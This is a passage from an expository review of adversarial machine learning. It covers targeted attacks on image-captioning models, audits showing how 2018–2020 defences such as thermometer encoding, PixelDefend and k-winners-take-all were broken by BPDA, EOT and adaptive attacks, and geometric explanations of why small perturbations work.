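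The best score was only 0.232, but even on clean pictures the two captioners' sentences had a METEOR score of just 0.300 with each other. Chen and colleagues therefore called their examples highly transferable. The target's meaning transferred reasonably well, but its exact wording did not. For example, when the target was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", Show-Attend-and-Tell wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air".

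The attacks did much worse in other tests. Chaturvedi and Garain gave their Show-and-Fool pictures to a version of Show-Attend-and-Tell with a different encoder, VGG16. It produced only 11 different captions for the whole set, and all of them correctly described the starting picture. Because these pictures had the smaller changes of the ordinary attack, the test can't separate the effect of those changes from that of the new encoder. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Xu, Wu and colleagues counted a success only when the second captioner wrote the exact target, which happened in 0% to 2.3% of cases across six pairings of three captioners. An exact match is a strict test, since two captioners often disagree about a clean picture, but the captions also had few of the target's words in the right positions.

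Chen and colleagues also say that their pictures fooled a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, with an ℓ2 change of 38.01. They give a METEOR score of 0.473 between "the original and transferred adversarial captions". If "original" means the captions of the clean pictures, this score is high, and NeuralTalk2 seems to have mostly kept describing what was there. If it means the target captions, the score is higher than Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell achieved on clean pictures, which seems unlikely. Overall, there is decent evidence that attacks transfer between captioners that share an encoder design, though this required larger changes to the pictures, and little evidence that they transfer to other captioners.

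### Which sentences can an attacker choose?

The 95.8% success rate applies to sentences that Show-and-Tell already writes. In Chen and colleagues' demonstration code, the attacker supplies a second picture, and the captioner's sentence for it becomes the target. They chose this design because a captioner trained without passive sentences, for example, can't be expected to write one.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tried a few targets unlike the usual captions. Of three captioners, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced a passive sentence, and none produced a relative clause. This small test suggests that attacks said to produce "any caption" can produce only captions of the usual kind. An attacker could make Show-and-Tell describe a stop sign as a teddy bear on a bed, but probably could not make it write a threat or an advertisement, because MSCOCO captions contain few sentences like that.

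None of Chen and colleagues' tests included a defence. Adversarial training was already the most promising defence for classifiers, and a captioner could use an adversarially trained encoder, but the results don't show how much that would help. The main results are also for a white-box attacker, who has the weights of both networks.

### Fixing words at chosen positions

An attacker using Show-and-Fool can target a whole sentence or a set of words in any order. In 2019, Yan Xu and colleagues added an intermediate option, partial captions, which fix the words at some positions and leave the rest free. For example, the attacker might target "A man riding a ___ down a street" and accept whatever the captioner puts in the blank.

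The probability of a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete captions that fit it. With three gaps and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is 10¹² captions. Xu and colleagues proposed two ways around this:

- The first method, generalised expectation maximisation, estimates how likely each word is in each gap, then holds those estimates fixed while it improves the perturbation, and repeats. It keeps only the three likeliest words per gap, so three gaps give 27 combinations.
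- The second method, a structural support vector machine, fills each gap with the likeliest word. It then raises the probability of that sentence relative to the strongest rival sentence.

Show-and-Fool compares words one position at a time and assumes that all the earlier words are already correct. The second method, by Xu and colleagues, compares the target with a complete rival sentence, in which each word follows from the rival's own earlier words, and this is closer to how a captioner selects a caption.

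They attacked 1,000 MSCOCO images with five target captions each and made the partial captions by removing words from those captions. The third captioner, SCST, was trained partly by reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates for the first method.

| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell | SCST | Show-and-Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 99.2% | 44.0% |
| One word free | 91.5% | 91.7% | 50.3% |
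| Two words free | 75.9% | 74.4% | 40.9% |
| Three words free | 56.0% | 51.8% | 34.1% |
| One word fixed | 89.1% | 63.4% | 46.1% |
| Three words fixed | 89.2% | 78.4% | 49.6% |

A partial caption is an easier target than the complete caption it came from, because any image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial one. An attacker who wants three words free on Show-Attend-and-Tell could put the original words back, run the complete attack and succeed about 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the falling success rates to the uncertainty that free words add, but the drop to 56.0% comes from a weakness in the search and doesn't measure the captioner's robustness. The second method reached 75.3%, which is still well below 99%.

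The failures show how strongly words depend on their neighbours. For the target "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer", Show-Attend-and-Tell produced "A small of people playing soccer in a field". "Playing soccer" is such a common phrase that "soccer" filled the second blank, and the required words after it no longer fitted. Some successful attacks also produced ungrammatical captions. When the target required only the word "riding" at one position, the same captioner produced "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom".

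Show-and-Tell seems far more robust than the other two models in this table. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the picture entering the decoder only once, which gives it less influence on later words. Their success rates did fall from the first word of the caption to the seventh. But Chen and colleagues had reached a 95.8% success rate on a Show-and-Tell model, so the design alone can't offer much protection.

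The settings of the attack matter at least as much. When Xu and colleagues attacked the same trained copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had used, their first method succeeded 71.3% of the time and Show-and-Fool 65.9%. Xu and colleagues used the same c, the constant that sets the trade-off between distortion and success, for every picture. They also set κ to 10,000, so the limit on each margin had practically no effect. Chen and colleagues had searched for a suitable c for each picture and used κ = 1. The 65.9% figure alone would have made the captioner seem fairly hard to attack.

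The trade-off also affected attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell. As Xu and colleagues put more weight on keeping the change small, the average ℓ2 change fell from 8.64 to 0.27, and the success rate for complete captions fell from 99.6% to 1.2%. These distances are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and would be twice as large on Chen and colleagues' scale.

### Attacking the encoder alone

All these attacks need the decoder's weights. But many captioners used one of a few public image networks as their encoder, so an attacker may know much more about the encoder than about the decoder. If two pictures produce the same features, any decoder will process them the same way.

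Chaturvedi and Garain used this idea in 2019. They started with one photograph of food and changed it until its features resembled those of another picture:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_target)‖₂²,

where f is the encoder. The captioner then wrote exactly the same sentence for both pictures in 56.9% of cases for Show-and-Tell and 50.3% for Show-Attend-and-Tell. The attack took about 8 seconds per picture, compared with 178 for Show-and-Fool on the same machine. But the changes to the Show-and-Tell pictures averaged about 16 grey levels per value, more than 25 times as much as with Show-and-Fool. The attack also worked less well with the encoder's public weights than with the adjusted weights inside the captioner, which an outsider would not normally have.

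Aafaq and colleagues describe their 2021 attack as the first to control captions through the encoder alone, although Chaturvedi and Garain's attack did so earlier. Aafaq's group added a generator, a network trained to produce perturbations that make a source picture's features match those of a target picture. They limited the change to each pixel value to ε on the scale from −1 to 1.

At ε = 0.05, or about six grey levels, Show-and-Tell produced the target picture's exact caption in 31.9% of cases and Show-Attend-and-Tell in 39.3%. At ε = 0.3, these rates rose to 64.1% and 66.7%, or to 90.1% and 95.3% if any METEOR score above 0.15 counts as a match. But an ε of 0.3 allows a pixel value to change by 38 grey levels, far more than the 4 usually allowed in attacks on ImageNet classifiers.

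Aafaq and colleagues report a success rate of 66.7% for their method on Show-and-Tell, compared with 22.4% and 34.5% for the earlier classifier-only attacks. The 66.7% appears to be a slip, since their detailed results give 64.1% for Show-and-Tell at that distortion and 66.7% for the other captioner. Either figure is well above the earlier ones, even though their attack had to produce an exact caption and the earlier attacks needed only a related word. Matching hidden features therefore does seem much more effective than changing the encoder's label, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the two tests used different pictures and targets.

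The attacker still needs to know the encoder. In *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a generator whose perturbations also misled a commercial captioning service and captioners with other designs. Their attack is untargeted, so the attacker can make the description wrong but can't choose what it says. *AICAttack* (2024) uses an evolutionary search over selected pixels and needs no access to the captioner's internals.

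## 2018 to 2020: how published defences came to look stronger than they were

By 2018, researchers usually tested new defences against strong iterative attacks such as PGD, and many reported that the attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted thirteen defence papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Nine of these claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and the team tested all nine defences, each under the threat model specified in its paper.

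Seven of the nine defences looked strong because they relied on obfuscated gradients. Like defensive distillation, they made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients into three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) and developed a way around each.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it is wrong or doesn't exist, often because the defence contains an operation with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network sees it. On the 0-to-255 scale, the levels are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 102, so a tiny change doesn't affect the loss and the slope is zero. The slope is undefined only at the jumps between levels, such as the one between 93 and 94. PGD moves each value by the sign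 of its slope, which is zero here, so it never leaves its starting point.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a model. The forward pass runs the image through to get the loss, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the image, combining the slopes of all the operations on the way. BPDA keeps the forward pass exact. On the backward pass, it replaces the troublesome operation with a similar one that has a useful slope. Rounding changes a value only a little, so the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

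1. Round the current image and run the network on the result, just as the defence does.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image. Everything after the rounding is an ordinary network, so this gradient is informative.
3. Use that gradient as if it belonged to the unrounded image, and take a PGD step.
4. Repeat from the new unrounded image.

For a network f behind a preprocessing step g, an attacker can approximate the gradient of f(g(x)) at x by the gradient of f at g(x).

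If the pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and the loss rises when the network receives a lower value, BPDA first moves the pixel to 98, 96 and 94. These all still round to 102, so the loss stays the same, and an attack that relied on the true slope would have stopped. The fourth step reaches 92, which rounds to 85, so the defence's rounding turns a change of 8 in the pixel into a change of 17 in the network's input.

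This example also shows why rounding offers little real protection. If pixel values are spread evenly, 8 in every 17 are close enough to a jump in the direction the attacker wants. Each of those shifts by 17 after rounding and the others don't shift, so the average shift is 8, the same as without rounding. For a linear classifier, rounding would on average have no effect on the worst case, although it stops PGD completely.

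BPDA is more effective when only the backward pass uses the stand-in. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack was useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each step is slightly wrong.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They built a special attack for the discrete inputs, and it left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA replaced each step from zero to one with a smooth ramp and left 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone,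 probably because the network had trained against the weaker attack.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image. The gradient depends on those choices, so a step that helps the attacker under one set may do nothing under the next. One ImageNet defence resized each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allowed about 12,500 combinations of size and position.

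The designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". But an attacker doesn't need to go through every combination. Expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from 2017, looks for an image that fools the model on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random draws:

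g ≈ (1/k) · (∇ₓ loss(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓ loss(tₖ(x), y)),

where t₁ to tₖ are random transformations, drawn afresh at every step. Suppose the randomness adds noise to each slope that is three times as large as the slope itself. If the noise follows a normal distribution, one draw gives the right sign 63% of the time and the average of 36 draws gives it 98% of the time.

EOT reduced the resizing defence's accuracy to 0%. It also made the model give a randomly chosen target label for every image, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the wrong answer ten times out of ten. The designers' own attack had failed because it fitted its fixed set of combinations too closely.

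### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to clean an image before classifying it. PixelDefend changes the pixels one by one to make the image more probable under a model of natural images. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image G(z). It searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead of the input.

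Both procedures are loops, so differentiating through them is like differentiating through a very deep network. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left at the end. If each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. The PixelDefend paper cited this problem and the amount of computation required as reasons why nobody could attack the whole system.

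Athalye and colleagues got around it by reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning step leaves every such image alone. There is then no loop to differentiate through. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself, so the attacker searches over z:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z)),

where the loss is low when the classifier errs. This found an adversarial example for every MNIST digit tried, with changes about 1.4 times as large as an undefended classifier required. Adversarial examples therefore exist even among the pictures that the generator can produce, which the defence had assumed to be safe.

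But the result applies only to an ideal Defense-GAN. The real one's search is imperfect and often returns a different picture from the one the attacker supplied, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which left accuracy at 55%. Defense-GAN is the one defence of the seven that they defeated only partly. Against PixelDefend, they used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, and accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

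### The nine defences compared

The table gives each defence without any added adversarial training. Distances marked ℓ2 are root-mean-square changes per pixel value.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Obfuscated gradients | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
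| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Shattered | None (a detector) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | One-step tests only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | Vanishing | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | None | About 47% | 47% |
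| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | None | 16% | 15% |

Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. "Completely" is a slight overstatement, because two of the six kept 9% and 5% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues also blur the count in their conclusion, which mentions "circumventing seven of nine accepted defenses" without noting that one was only partly broken. Only the two forms of adversarial training kept their reported accuracy.

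Local intrinsic dimensionality is a statistic, based on the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, that tends to be higher for adversarial examples. The paper that proposed it reported that every attempt to evade a detector based on it had failed. Athalye and colleagues used existing techniques to raise the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers on ordinary adversarial examples, without taking the detector into account. The detector accepted 97% of these examples, compared with 98% of clean images.

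### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a researcher suspect the gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has more information. Examples transferred from another model had reduced the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding to 67%, when the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
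- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. It should always succeed, if only by replacing the picture with a different one. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, an unlimited Carlini-Wagner attack had succeeded less than 5% of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

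Several of these signs were visible in the original papers, so a careful reader could have questioned the results without running any code. But the absence of all five is weak evidence that a defence is sound, because some defences that add random noise to the network obfuscate gradients without showing the signs. Although Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had come to treat it as a sufficient test.

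### Weak attacks as a poor proxy for risk

In the same month as the audit, Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions by a different route. A defence can lower its measured risk by lowering its true risk, which is real robustness, or by widening the gap between true and measured risk, which is called obscurity. A researcher who keeps adjusting a design until the measured risk looks good will accept either. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether any given evaluation would have found adversarial examples if they existed. The answer is often clear before anyone runs a test. For instance, there is no particular reason to expect an attack on an undefended copy of the network to find the weaknesses of the defended one.

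To measure obscurity, they used an attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random directions, much as Ilyas and colleagues did. It compares points a finite distance apart, so it can work where the exact gradient is missing or misleading. PixelDefend had 75% accuracy against one-step examples transferred from the undefended network, but about 10% against SPSA, close to the audit's 9%. Because the two attacks are unrelated, their agreement is good evidence that PixelDefend had little robustness. SPSA also cut accuracy from 15% to 0% on an ImageNet network that applied JPEG compression to its inputs, at a budget of only 2/255.

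The high-level guided denoiser won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks, but the attackers did not know which defence they faced. Its designers' "white-box" test used examples made for the classifier alone. Because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network, Uesato and colleagues could run PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, and accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0%.

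The same method can also provide evidence that a defence works. An adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. If training had merely hidden the gradient, SPSA should have found many more such images.

### The 2019 guidelines

The audit won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Carlini, who co-wrote it, posted a page of advice for defenders, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018). In February 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* replaced it with a much longer guide. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own finished designs. The attacks should be adaptive, meaning designed for that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In their view, good results against an attacker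 who doesn't know about the defence are a bare minimum.

Most of the specific checks are meant to catch a faulty attack. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the attack had not converged. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence needed a million. Iterative attacks should start from at least ten random points. Researchers should also try one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only labels.

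A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget can show that an attack is broken. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still above chance at that budget, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that exist.

For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and checking that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it. They also suggest attacking the model without the defence, and testing any new attack on a model already known to be weak.

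They describe the checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and its first item is an instruction not to follow it mindlessly. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how easily that can happen. An appendix covers most items in a line or two, and the entry for clean accuracy reads "We reported." It also counts the standard Carlini-Wagner attack as adaptive, although it does include another attack designed for the model. A completed checklist is little evidence of how hard anyone tried to break a defence, though none of this shows that this one is weak.

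### Thirteen more defences

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether the reported results had become reliable. Most of the thirteen papers included an explicit adaptive analysis, but at least three did not.

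Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences using only techniques that were already well known. The table shows the defences with comparable figures, all on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | No direct attack without gradients | 50.0% | 0.16% |
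| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged failed attacks | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Did not average over randomness | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training, classifier with detectors | Wrong loss | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors only | Wrong loss | 55% | 37% |

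"Circumvented" here means that accuracy fell well below the reported figure, though not necessarily to zero. Accuracy with mixup inference was 43.9%, but the underlying network had 42.5% without the defence, so the defence added almost nothing. ME-Net's 32% is below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same architecture. As with thermometer encoding, a network trained against a weak attack had learned to resist only that attack.

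Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to each illustrate a different idea, rather than at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period was weak. But they reported on every defence they picked, whatever the outcome.

### Too few steps

Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, in the hope that no single perturbation will fool them all. This design should not hide the gradient, and the original evaluation included many attacks. But three of them, including PGD, were nearly identical, and each took only ten steps, with a step size of one tenth of the perturbation budget. Starting from the original image, a pixel value could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

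Two results in the paper looked odd to Tramèr and colleagues. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, at 30.4% against 27.8%. PGD also tended to do worse than the same attack without a random start, when random starts usually help. Both suggested that the attacks had stopped too early, so they began with the authors' own code and strengthened the attack bit by bit:

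| Cumulative change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Changing two numbers in the original attack removed nearly four fifths of the reported accuracy. A different attack, which follows the decision boundary as the Boundary Attack does, then removed the rest.

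### The wrong loss

Asymmetrical adversarial training was a much harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It adds one detector per class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector scores the image, and the system rejects it if the score is too low. Adversarial training teaches each detector to give low scores to altered images of other classes.

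The designers had written a two-stage adaptive attack. It first made the classifier choose any wrong class, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a dog "cat", the cat detector gives it −2, the truck detector gives it 1, and the system rejects scores below 0. The attack keeps raising the truck score because it is the highest. But the system uses only the cat detector's score, so it rejects the image however high the truck score gets.

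Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class t at a time. Their attack changes the image just enough for the classifier to choose t, then uses the rest of the budget to raise the score from t's detector. They ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detection threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

In another version of the defence, the detectors do the classifying, and the image gets the label of the detector with the highest score. The original attack again raised the top wrong score, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Using a targeted loss instead lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, so these figures are probably close to the true values, though no attack can prove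 that.

This fault differs from an obfuscated gradient because even a perfect optimiser would have failed with the designers' loss. A higher value did not always mean a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss without this defect consistent. The same problem affected a detector that compared a network's logits before and after adding random noise to the image. The detector could recognise images made by PGD, which makes a network unusually confident, and by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which stops unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of a real image from another class, and continued to match when noise was added. This reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to zero.

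### Parts that the attack never tested

Several teams had attacked only part of their system, or had left in a component that disabled the attack. A defence based on the Fourier transform compressed each MNIST digit before classifying it, to protect against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. The original tests used adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and compression removed their effect. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, the median attack had to change 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

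The defence based on error-correcting codes hindered attacks by accident. It combined many networks, each of which answered a different yes-or-no question about the image. To merge the answers, the software mapped each network's output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm for the attack. Rounding errors in these steps corrupted the gradient. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the Carlini-Wagner logit margin reduced accuracy under attack from 57% to below 20%, and targeting each wrong class five times reduced it to below 5%.

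The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can erase the picture. This was a clear warning that the defence's robustness had been overestimated, but the paper cited the steep fall of the same accuracy curve as crucial evidence that the defence was not masking gradients.

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to disrupt the gradients that attacks use. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero, so changing the input by less than 0.1% can activate a different set of units. The original paper tested the defence with gradient attacks and with examples transferred from a separately trained copy. It described the transfer attack as the strongest black-box attack, although transfer often fails even between networks of the same design. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps in the gradient by averaging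 it over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced accuracy from the 50.0% previously measured under attack to 0.16%.

### Why the mistakes kept happening

Most of these methodological errors were easy to correct once somebody looked. They were missed partly because the people who tested a defence had usually built it. A failed attack was good news for them, so they had little reason to look for a bug. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". None of these studies measured how much such incentives mattered, but almost all the errors made defences look better, as one would expect if researchers stopped checking once they had good results.

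Few outside researchers re-tested published defences. Carlini (2019) said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, that there were several hundred defence papers and that most had quickly failed. Yet Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Checking was also slow. Only four of the nine ICLR defences had complete public code at the time of the audit, and the auditors spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. By 2020, code for all thirteen defences was available publicly or on request, and Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that breaking them took two months.

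Tramèr and colleagues think that attack papers are partly to blame. These papers usually presented only the final, successful attack and left out the failed attempts and the reasoning that led to it. Defenders then copied attacks that had worked on other defences and called them adaptive.

### What the defenders replied

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate, and the other did not respond.

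Some replies narrowed the original claim. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the input transformations, told Athalye and colleagues that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt images from patches. That may be true, but it assumes a weaker attacker than the audit's white-box threat model. Ma and colleagues said they had meant local intrinsic dimensionality only as a way to study adversarial examples, never as a defence. This is a fair objection to counting it among the six broken defences, although they had also argued that it was hard to evade. Another team, whose detector counts how many attack steps it takes to change an image's label, had left the sign function out of PGD. They said this was intentional, but Tramèr and colleagues thought the standard version would probably have made a better detector.

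The auditors also made a mistake. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Carlini, 2020) reported a flaw in their implementation of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in every layer. The published attack failed against a correct implementation. An attack adapted to use BPDA cut accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031, so the audit was still right that the defence could be broken, but its evidence had been wrong for more than two years. Carlini took sole responsibility and noted that the flawed implementation had needed a different setting from the one in the original paper, which should have revealed the error. The error was found only because both teams had released their code.

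## 2018 to 2026: explanations of why small perturbations work

By 2018, researchers could fool almost any undefended image network, but they disagreed about why it was so easy. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which explains only part of the evidence. Later explanations are based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, faint but useful patterns in the training images, or the way networks store what they learn.

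### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues asked whether a tiny error rate is enough to put a mistake close to almost every input. They chose a task simple enough to analyse exactly, in which a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3.

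A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Suppose a classifier gets everything wrong in a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, this cap begins at a height of 0.98, far from most points. In 500 dimensions it begins at about 0.10, because only 1% of points are higher than that. A typical point, near the equator, is therefore only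 about 0.10 away from an error.

A cap is also the best case for the defender, since any other region of the same area is closer to the average point. For an error rate μ, the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error is roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about two in a million. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, whatever their design.

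Adversarial examples are still avoidable on this task. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly with unlimited training data. With a million training points it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid had the wrong width along well over half of its 500 axes. These inaccuracies cancelled out on random points, but an attacker can choose a point where they add up.

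Handwritten digits don't fit the theory so well. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary error region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from the average digit in ℓ2. An ordinary network got 0.7% of digits wrong, and its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a region can hold 1% of them and still be far from the rest. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows errors about five times as far away, and something else must explain why the network's errors were so close. They also pointed out that adversarial training had made networks more robust without lowering their test error, which should be impossible if the sphere were a good model of real images.

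### Limits that apply to every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved limits for pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures. By the tighter of their ℓ2 bounds, the share of the class that is either misclassified or within ε of a different label is at least

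1 − U · Φ(−2.51ε).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and U is the class's highest density divided by the density of pictures spread evenly over the whole space. If the class is spread evenly over half the space, U is 2. With U = 2 and ε = 1, at least 98.8% of the class's pictures are misclassified or vulnerable, for any classifier and any number of pixels.

But nearly all the pictures in such a class would look like television static. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture instead stays within half of its range, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, more than 50 times the usual budget of 0.5. Photographs are more concentrated still, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If photographs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full image space, U is infinite. In that case, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little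 noise to each picture, which makes U finite but not necessarily small. They accept that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images or the limits that follow from it.

Human perception also counts against this explanation. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including a person. If it applied to photographs at today's perturbation budgets, people would misread most photographs or change their answers after tiny alterations. This objection is good but not conclusive, because nobody can compute gradients through a person to find the most misleading changes.

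Shafahi and colleagues are more convincing on the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a square block. When the side of the picture doubles, the ℓ2 length of a change also doubles, and they proved that the best achievable robustness does too. Yet networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the pictures grew. After adversarial training, robustness scaled as the theorem predicts. The growing vulnerability therefore came from ordinary training, since the extra pixels did not make the task harder to do robustly.

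Digits enlarged to 56×56 have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks trained on the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers U. That is plausible, though they did not measure U for either dataset.

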